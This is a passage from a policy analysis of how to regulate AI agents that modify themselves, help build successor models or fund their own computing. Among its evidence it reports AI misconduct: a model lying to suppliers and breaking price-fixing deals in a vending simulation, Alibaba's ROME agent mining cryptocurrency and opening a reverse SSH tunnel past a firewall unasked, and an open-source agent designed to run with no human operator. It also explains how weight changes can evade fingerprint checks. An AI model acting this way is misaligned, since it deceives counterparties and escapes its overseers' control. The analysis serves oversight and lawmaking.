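Later systems have made much larger gains. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its records from several tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's, before it edits itself. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. A regulator who had tested the model only in its original scaffold would have badly underestimated what it could do.

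Ren and colleagues removed the programming tests from the self-improvement process. Their system writes several modified versions of an agent, inspects the code, and combines the changes that seem compatible, checking only that the result runs properly. On 60 tasks from a harder version of SWE-bench, the agent's score rose from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took almost nine times as long. An agent that improves itself this way needs less computing time and leaves fewer test runs for anyone to notice.

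In the original system, people had written the procedure that decides what to improve, and the agents could not edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents*. Their agents gave themselves a persistent memory and a way to track performance, and these improvements carried over from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics. The researchers stress that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models stayed frozen, and people still set the tasks and the scoring.

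### How models change their own weights

An agent can also produce the material for its own retraining. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. An ordinary training program then adjusts the model's weights to fit those statements. The updated model is tested on questions about the passage without seeing it, and the researchers use the self-edits that led to good scores to train the model to write better ones.

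In tests of SEAL, a model with seven billion parameters answered 32.7% of questions about a set of passages correctly before any update. Training on the passages raised this only to 33.5%. Training on statements the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% once the model had practised writing them, slightly more than with statements from the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for eight visual puzzles. It succeeded 72.5% of the time after practising this choice, against 20% without practice, but the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. Scores on earlier passages also fell as updates accumulated. People supplied the passages, the questions and the training program, so the model controlled only part of its own modification.

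Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, did away with training. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters its graded answers to practice problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. The model looks for the cause of its errors, writes an edit, and compares its answers with and without the edit. One tool it can use replaces a matrix of weights W with

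W − α u uᵀ W,

where u is a direction of length one in the model's internal signals. With α at 0.5, the matrix contributes half as much in that direction as before.

The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The original model had often repeated itself endlessly, and on one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times and never answered. Two of the eight sessions produced a clear improvement, and in five the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The preprint dates from 19 November 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. If the result holds up, an agent could change its weights in a few hours on a single processor, without anything that looks like a training run. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), published two days later, reports a household agent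 of the same size that edits its weights between tasks and tests each change against the unchanged version.

Participants in London discussed a ban on models that update their own weights in real time. Such a ban might cover that household agent. It would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes its scaffold rather than its weights, even though scaffold changes have so far produced much larger gains than weight updates.

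### Two ways to approve changes in advance

The EU's AI Act already covers AI systems that change after sale. The developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess it before sale and establish that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification", and requires a new assessment, if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

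The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A company that makes software for reading X-rays, for example, can ask the FDA to approve future retraining along with the product. Its plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the company will develop and test them. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

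The FDA's model suits agents better, because an agency reviews the tests before any change takes place. Under the EU's model, developers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, and somebody must judge after each unplanned change whether it affects compliance. The EU rules also leave out most agents, such as one that books flights, because they are not high-risk.

Neither model was meant for a product that chooses its own changes. Nobody could have listed the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements in advance. But instead of listing each change, a plan for the travel agent could set limits, such as allowing new tools that read timetables but none that make payments. It could also require every new version to pass a fixed set of tests. The episode with the markers shows why the plan should keep the tests, and the records they rely on, where the agent cannot edit them.

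### What a fingerprint can detect

An inspector can compare digital fingerprints to check whether code or weights have changed. A standard calculation turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the string matches that of the approved version, the file is almost certainly the same. This is an easy and reliable way to catch changes to scaffold code and weights on a developer's own machines, provided that the agent does not control the machine that runs the calculation. On a private computer, there may be nobody to run the check.

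The fingerprint also has to cover everything the machine loads, not just the released model file. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) trained new facts into compressed models, which store each weight as one of 16 rounded values. They moved the weights so slightly that each still rounded to its stored value. The models recalled 83 to 99% of the facts, yet rounding the weights again gave back exactly the released values. The changes were kept in a separate file, so an inspector who checked only the released file would find nothing wrong.

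Checking the weights alone would also miss a rewritten scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, note that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly tie new assessments to training. A scaffold that an agent rewrites between assessments may therefore go unexamined.

Fingerprints are of little use for memory, because memory is supposed to change. The travel agent's notes would have a new fingerprint after every customer, whether the agent had recorded a seat preference or written "do not wait for confirmation before paying". Somebody would have to read the notes, or the operator would have to enforce the payment limit in a program that doesn't use them.

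### How small changes add up

Suppose a regulator allows any change to an agent that increases how often it acts without asking its owner by no more than one percentage point over the previous version. An agent that starts at 2% could reach 22% after 20 changes without breaking the rule. If the regulator instead compares each version with the last one a person examined, the agent cannot go above 3% until someone examines it again. The word "significantly" in the Global Call's example has the same weakness, because it does not specify which earlier version to compare with.

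The harm from a single change can also be too small to detect. Liu, Lu and colleagues periodically issued a new compressed file to make room for more facts. All five reissues they measured lowered the model's average test score, by a mean of 0.8 points, but none lowered it by more than the margin of error, so a reviewer who judged each change separately would have approved all five.

Changes that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. A tool that reads incoming mail and a tool that runs programs may each be harmless, but an agent with both might run a program sent by a stranger. Testing twenty changes one at a time leaves the 190 possible pairs untested.

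However, improvements don't necessarily keep accumulating. If an agent's score starts at V and cannot exceed a ceiling B, its total gains are at most B − V, so they must eventually shrink. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that frozen weights impose such a ceiling, but that rewriting the scaffold may let an agent keep finding new improvements as it approaches that ceiling. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. Qwen's rise from 50.8% to 93.3% suggests that the ceiling can be far above the starting score.

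### The seven tests

The table compares a ban on all self-modification with a narrower one. Under the narrower ban, an operator may not let an agent change its scaffold code, its weights, or the limits and monitoring that apply to it, except under an approved plan.

| Test | All self-modification | Unapproved changes to code, weights or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Grave, irreversible harm | Rarely | Possible, if the agent removes its limits |
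| Little lawful value lost | No | Mostly, if approval is quick |
| Inspectors would agree | Yes, but they would find most agents in breach | Mostly |
| Detection before harm | Poor for memory | Good on a developer's machines, poor elsewhere |
| Someone to hold responsible | Usually | Usually, less often with open weights |
| Few substitute routes | No | No |
| Small gain for a cheat | No | No |

Self-modification is easier to undo than replication, because an operator who kept the old version can restore it. The harm is hard to reverse mainly when the changed agent then does something else, such as copying itself to machines its operator does not control. The narrower ban would still allow useful research, but an agent would have to stop whenever an improvement fell outside its plan.

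The main weakness of both bans is that there are other ways to get the same result. An agent could edit a second agent instead of itself, or an engineer could install the changes the agent suggests. The narrower ban also still lets an agent edit its notes and instructions, which can change its behaviour a great deal. A company that cheated might gain a much better product without paying for a training run, so competitors would have reason to suspect one another.

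The case for a strict ban is strongest for changes to an agent's own limits and monitoring. An AI agent that books travel does not need to edit the program that caps its spending, and a fingerprint of that program would reveal an edit even if the comment attached to it looked harmless. For other changes to code and weights, requiring an approved plan would preserve more of the benefit than a ban. A new review would follow once the agent differed by a set amount from the last version a person checked.

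## Successor-building: AI systems that develop the next AI

A successor is a different model from the agents that built it, and people may understand it less well. The second sentence of the Beijing red line covers new systems of similar or greater abilities, and requires the same human approval and assistance for them as for copies. A company whose agents trained such a model without anyone's consent would clearly be in breach.

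No frontier developer is known to work like that. People at these companies approve the work and take part in it, so on a literal reading the companies comply, however little those people contribute. Salvaggio notes Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company accepted into its own software. An engineer who writes the other 20% is plainly assisting, but it is less clear whether an engineer who reads a summary in the evening and starts the next job is. The Beijing text does not specify how much assistance is enough.

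### Where ordinary development ends

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that others use the term much more loosely, for something like Ball's weak recursion. They prefer to ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

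Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration need not arrive together. Progress in a fully automated laboratory might slow down if each discovery were harder than the last, and a laboratory staffed by people might speed up a great deal before AI replaced any of them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this second possibility. A law that applied only once people had left the process could therefore come too late.

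The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, launched a project on recursive self-improvement with a grant of $875,000 because nobody has agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause (Institute for Security and Technology). The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify thresholds of risk that regulators could use and work out who should respond when a system reaches one. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the institute's series, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

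It makes sense to look at configurations, because the same model can be harmless in one arrangement and alarming in another. Suppose a company could use its model A to develop model B in any of these ways:

- Engineers choose the experiments, and A writes the code for them.
- A proposes experiments and runs the ones that engineers pick.
- A chooses and runs the experiments, and engineers decide whether to start the main training run.
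- A also starts the main training run, grades the result and puts B to work on model C.

A might write the same amount of code in all four arrangements, so its share of the code is weak evidence of which one a company has. In the last one, B can be built without anyone agreeing to it. If A chooses the experiments but engineers decide on the training run, someone has to agree, but that helps only if the engineers can judge A's work. A sensible regulator would ask for more at that point, such as an outside examination of A for hidden faults it might pass on to B.

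### When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

How dangerous the last arrangement is depends partly on whether each generation arrives faster than the one before. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Assume that AI does all the research, and that a model twice as capable does twice as much research in a month. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes

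2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If r is 0.5, it takes twice as long. The table shows the length of each doubling in months, starting from a year.

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 31 years | 5 years | under 3 years |

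All three columns describe a fully automated laboratory, and in one of them progress nearly stops. With r at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that capability would become infinite after 41 months. That is impossible, so one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. The assumptions are that r never changes, that a single number describes capability, and that a fixed supply of chips never holds up the research.

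Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways r could fall. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further improvements can at most double that. Progress could also slow if two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress would be fast at first, then slow down until AI learned to improve the other step.

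People still do much of the research, which weakens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength by multiplying the return to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one.

They put the return to research, which corresponds to r, at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. To measure the effect of better algorithms, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The loop would therefore sustain itself if a gain of 4.5 points were enough to double research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort per point.

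The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even that would be a productivity gain of only about 9% per point. If this were the only factor, and staff and chips stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before.

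Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and expect the 9% to be rising. In one comparison, an Anthropic model called Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But chips for experiments could run short. Agents might also become excellent at making improvements that a computer can check but remain poor at finding new ideas. AI would then advance quickly in programming and mathematics but much less elsewhere.

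### What the companies' own figures measure

The most widely quoted figure, Claude's 80% share of merged code, is a better measure of code output than of research. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If people wrote nearly all the earlier code, they would now be writing about 160 lines for every 100 they wrote then, despite the high AI share. The 80% figure also gives a routine test the same weight as a few lines that change how the model learns.

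Anthropic's index of who "leads" its research comes closer to what a regulator would want to know. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This extends six months of growth a long way. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings, and if people keep the most important projects, Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the projects.

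OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people direct it. The words "well-defined" leave out the choice of what to research. They also leave room for a good deal of help, since in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

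The largest reported gains come from staff surveys. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort in informal polls and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. If programming takes up half of a project and becomes 12 times as fast, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. People also misjudge their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found AI had made engineers slower.

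### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the progress itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys. They compared how fast Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown before and after October 2025.

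Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. On those estimates, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. AI would then be multiplying the company's pace by about 1.7, a large effect but far below the factor of 12 that employees reported.

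The result depends heavily on choices about the data. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A system card for one of Anthropic's released models had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR says its figure is higher because it included unreleased models (Infobae). METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

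Critics have disputed both the measurement and the explanation. Salvaggio extends his doubts about automatically checked tasks to METR's benchmarks. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind objected that the public evidence lacked rigour and that spending on computing power had grown even faster than capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ball replies that Anthropic's agents write code and design experiments on other chips, a use that developers have expanded enormously.

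Ball's point matters for forecasts, because a company can run only as many agents as it can pay for. AI is still part of the explanation, since those chips run the AI that does the research. Ball's point also helps reconcile METR's finding with the calculation by Cunningham, who also works for METR. He and his colleagues ask what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing. METR measured a company that was using far more of both, so its models could improve twice as fast even though the loop was too weak to sustain itself. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this.

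Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and give other companies a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Those are fair reasons to withhold the details from competitors, but not from a regulator.

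### What could serve as a legal trigger

A ban or a mandatory review needs an observable trigger. The table shows how four possible triggers would work for a developer who wants to comply and for one who wants to evade the law.

| Trigger | Honest developer | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few human hours per training run | Could trip it by using better tools | Adds staff who do little |
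| Too large a share of decisions made by AI | Has to guess what counts as a decision | Has people make many trivial decisions |
| Too rapid progress | Gets a wide range of estimates | Leaves out its best unreleased models |
| A model takes a forbidden role in building its successor | Records who authorised each step | Has people sign whatever the model proposes |

The hours people spend developing a model are easy to count but have little to do with how much they control its design. A small team might train a modest model in 2,000 hours without AI help, while a large company's staff could spend 200,000 hours on a model even though an agent chose every important feature.

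The share of decisions made by agents is a more relevant measure, but it is very easy to manipulate. If agents make 90 of a project's 100 decisions, the company can cut their share from 90% to 9% by having staff approve 900 file names, without changing anything important.

Anthropic has already tried something like a test based on speed of progress, since its safety policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of progress. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company conceded in a private version that the speed might already have doubled, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR thought that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development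 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The disagreement continued into the autumn. Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' work and thought that the company already had. Both views could have been honest. A legal limit at twice the earlier rate would fall well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a company could dispute almost any finding against it. The limit would also apply only after the acceleration had begun, and it could catch a company whose human researchers had had an unusually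 productive year.

A rule about the model's role would be easier to apply. Lawmakers could list a few steps that an agent may not take on its own authority:

- set the goals for a new model;
- start a training run above a certain size;
- change the tests that the new model has to pass;
- let the new model work on its own successor.

A named employee would have to authorise each of these. Agents could still write code, suggest ideas and run small experiments, so the rule would not affect most current work. An inspector could check whether any agent's account had permission to start a large run, without having to estimate anyone's productivity.

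A dishonest company could still tell its employee to sign everything. The inspector could look for some clues in the records, such as a manager who approved 300 proposals in a row, each within a minute, and ask that manager to explain a few of them. This would not prove that the manager understood the new model, but a false record with a person's name on it is more useful evidence for a prosecutor than an optimistic estimate of speed.

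Fast progress would be more useful as a reason to investigate than as an offence. For example, if a company's rate of progress rose by half, evaluators could check whether its staff still understood the changes that agents proposed. A waiting period like Amodei's would give them time. Evaluators would also need better data than companies publish now. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A regulator could collect the same figures confidentially.

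### The seven tests

The table compares a ban on all use of AI to build AI with a ban on letting an agent take any of the four steps without a named person's authority.

| Test | All use of AI to build AI | The four steps without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Grave, irreversible harm | Not from most uses | Possible, if people lose control of the loop |
| Little lawful value lost | No | Yes, at present |
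| Inspectors would agree | Mostly, but they would find every major developer in breach | On who authorised a step, but not always on whether they understood it |
| Detection before harm | Poor, since AI-written code can look like any other | Fair inside a cooperative company, poor elsewhere |
| Someone to hold responsible | Yes | Yes |
| Few substitute routes | No | No |
| Small gain for a cheat | No | Not for long |

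Responsibility is clearer for successor-building than for replication, because an abandoned agent on a rented server could not train a frontier model. Training one takes a company with many chips and the staff to run them.

Under the broad ban, a developer in Anthropic's position would have to give up all help from AI and, by METR's figures, would need about 20 months to make the progress it now makes in 12. A rival that secretly kept using AI would make the same progress about eight months sooner, so few companies or countries would trust one another to comply.

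The narrower ban would disrupt little work today because AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The ban would preserve a person's opportunity to refuse a step, but it would not stop rapid progress, since engineers could authorise every step and still double their pace. A company could also still speed up the next model by reinvesting its revenue in more chips. If agents come to make these development decisions better than people do, a developer will gain more by quietly handing them over, so lawmakers would find the rule easiest to introduce before that happens.

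## Self-funding: agents that earn, hold and spend money for their own upkeep

An existing agent needs only a server and someone to pay for it, usually the agent's owner, to keep running, whereas building a successor takes a company with thousands of chips. An agent that could pay for its own server would keep running after its owner lost interest.

### Four kinds of agent finance

| What the agent does | Example | Who can stop the money? | Should a ban cover it? |
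|---|---|---|---|
| Spends a person's budget | Books flights with its owner's card | The owner | No |
| Earns for an owner | Runs a web shop and pays the takings into the owner's account | The owner | No |
| Holds assets that no person controls | Keeps cryptocurrency that only it can spend | Often nobody | Yes |
| Pays for its own computing from its income | Rents a server with its translation fees | Whoever controls the account, if anyone does | Only if no person controls the money |

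Paying for its own computing looks like the obvious thing to forbid, but it can be mere bookkeeping. If an owner tells a translation agent to take up to $100 a month for hosting out of its fees, the owner can still change the limit or close the account. An agent with no income at all could be much harder to stop. If it had $1 million that nobody else could touch and a server that cost $72 a day, it could run for 38 years. What matters is whether a person controls the money, so a ban could forbid operators to let their agents fund themselves, and define the term like this:

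> An agent funds itself if it holds assets or pays for computing, unless a named person (a) has approved the purpose, a spending limit and an end date, and (b) can see every payment and freeze the assets without the agent's help.

The end date is meant to catch agents that have been forgotten. The programmer who lost interest in a translation business would have complied at first, but would be in breach once the agent kept paying for servers after the approval expired. Requiring a power to freeze the funds rules out arrangements in which the owner only receives reports. An ordinary bank account meets this requirement, as does a cryptocurrency wallet that needs a second signature from a person.

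### What an agent would have to earn

A language model has to fit into the memory of specialised processors. A model with 35 billion parameters fits on a single Nvidia H100. One with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it needs a server with eight H100s. These chips have commonly rented for $2 to $4 an hour each. At $3, the hardware for the smaller model costs $72 a day and for the larger one $576.

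Programming is a plausible way for an agent to earn that. In September 2026 Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* recorded that GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of 30 programming tasks, at an average cost of $375.70 for the whole set, or about $45 for each task solved. If customers paid only for solutions that worked, a freelance agent built on Astra would lose money on such work if it charged less than $45 per solution.

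Astra is a closed model, and OpenAI could cut off an agent that used it. For an agent that runs an open model on a rented server, let n be the number of jobs it attempts in a day, p the share it completes successfully, f the fee for each success, and C the daily cost of the server. It breaks even when

n × p × f = C.

Suppose it finds 20 jobs a day at $40 each. The table shows its daily profit or loss.

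| Success rate | Income | One H100 ($72) | Eight H100s ($576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $8 | −$496 |
| 28% | $224 | $152 | −$352 |
| 50% | $400 | $328 | −$176 |
| 80% | $640 | $568 | $64 |

The agent breaks even at a success rate of 9% if it runs a smaller model on one chip, and 72% if it runs a larger model on eight. If chip rents halved, the larger model would need 36%. But if competition from other agents pushed the fee down to $10, the smaller model would need 36% and the larger one could not break even at any success rate. Progress in AI tends to lower both the price of computing, which makes self-funding easier, and the price of labour, which makes it harder.

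The example's least realistic assumption is probably the 20 customers a day. An agent that fails at most of its jobs would soon get bad reviews and have to spend time finding people who had not read them. But a server with eight chips can run many agents at once. If ten agents shared it and each found as much work, each would pay $57.60 and break even at a success rate of about 7%. Copying can therefore make self-funding cheaper, and agents can use any surplus to rent more servers, which raises the reproduction number.

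An agent with little to do could save most of this cost by paying a hosting company for each token (a piece of text about the length of a short word), but it would then depend on a company that can close its account. Staying independent costs much more, unless the agent steals the computing power. In that case, C is zero and the agent needs no income.

### Agents that run shops

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items. But it lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic concluded that it would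 not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius got newer models, software for keeping track of customers, and more machines, including ones in New York and London. Anthropic reports that the weeks with losses largely disappeared. The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate the agent and that it ran into legal trouble. Claudius earned money for an owner, since Anthropic ran the model and could end the experiment at any time. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who had reasons to shop there that strangers would not have.

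Andon Labs, the AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In its second version, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to the research institute Epoch AI. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments.

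The latest results come from a version in which several models competed for customers on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If it also started with $500, it made about $29 a day, which is not enough to rent even one H100.

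It would easily pay for computing by the token, though. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the simulated year. At an illustrative price of $5 per million, that comes to about a dollar a day, and rereading its earlier messages might cost as much again. On these figures, an agent that runs a shop competently could already pay for its own computing, as long as real customers behaved like simulated ones and a hosting company was willing to sell to it.

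Opus 5's methods were less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Opus 5 went further, signing price-fixing agreements while secretly charging less, and it broke 11 agreements in all, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). It also lied to suppliers. The agents were following Andon Labs' instruction to maximise profit, not trying to survive. But an agent that had to earn its server rent would have a similar incentive, and if it had no owner, a supplier it cheated would have no one to sue.

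### Agents with their own wallets

Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold money without a bank. The coins are entries in a public ledger, and whoever knows a secret number called the private key can spend them. A program can generate a key in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealander Andy Ayrey connected to a social media account in 2024, was the first agent to become famous for its wealth. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October somebody else created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus. The chatbot promoted the currency, and admirers sent the chatbot so many coins that its wallet was soon worth over $1 million on paper. Ayrey kept control of the wallet, so Truth Terminal would have been legal under the draft definition with a proper approval on file. The case shows that an agent may not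 have to break even by working, because it can also receive gifts.

Sigil, the developer of the 2026 open-source project Automaton, describes it as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its main selling points are the three powers that campaigners want to ban. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the program regularly checks its wallet balance, cuts spending when money runs low and stops at zero. It buys servers and the use of models from Conway Cloud. It pays in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, and needs no account, identity check or human registration.

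These agents still depend on people. Sigil has written about buying more servers for Conway Cloud, so a person with a supplier and presumably a bank account provides the machines the agents rent.

It is unclear whether many such agents can support themselves. On build or die, a platform that runs on the same principle, agents can sell services to people or to other agents, according to the platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*. One agent, described in build or die's *paid-apijj*, had completed six rounds of work and had less than a day's money left. One case is weak evidence about the others, but the break-even calculation suggests that running short of money may be common. Both platforms also let a person top up the balance, so a hobbyist who enjoys watching an unprofitable agent could keep it going for years.

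### The mining at Alibaba

The best-documented case of an agent taking computing power without being asked to did not involve a shortage of money. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on Alibaba's ROME model, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where ROME was being trained. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations for a currency's ledger. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder.

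The alerts recurred at irregular intervals. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted processors to mining and had once opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside computer get past the firewall. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks.

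This is good evidence that an agent can misuse computing power without being told to, though it rests on Alibaba's own investigation. It is weak evidence of self-funding, because the paper's account mentions no proceeds, wallet or attempt to buy anything, and Alibaba was already paying for the agent's computing. Mining on such processors generally earns far less than their rent, so it makes sense only for someone who isn't paying for them. The draft definition would cover ROME only if the coins went to a wallet that the agent could use. Otherwise, the incident was a misuse of Alibaba's machines, and the company could stop such misuse without a new law.

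### Can software own anything?

An AI system is not a legal person anywhere, so it cannot own property or sue. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American company law might let it do nearly the same things. A person would set up a limited liability company, put money in it, and sign an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions. Then the person would resign, leaving a company with no members. The company could own property and make contracts as the program directed.

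One obstacle is that many states follow a model law under which a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. In case a court disagrees, he suggests setting up two companies that own each other.

Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, has argued that legislators never intended the statutes to be read this way and that courts should reject the reading. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, thinks the arrangement would work and considers it dangerous, because criminals would find such companies useful and states compete for registration fees. No court is known to have settled the question.

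Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Neither law clearly stops Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in that scheme is the company. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from managing a company or owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would also make an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes.

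None of these laws prevents an agent from holding a private key. A person who finds the key to a stolen wallet can spend the coins without owning them, and so can an agent. Denying agents ownership mainly matters in court, where an agent could not defend its claim to the money and the authorities could seize whatever they could reach.

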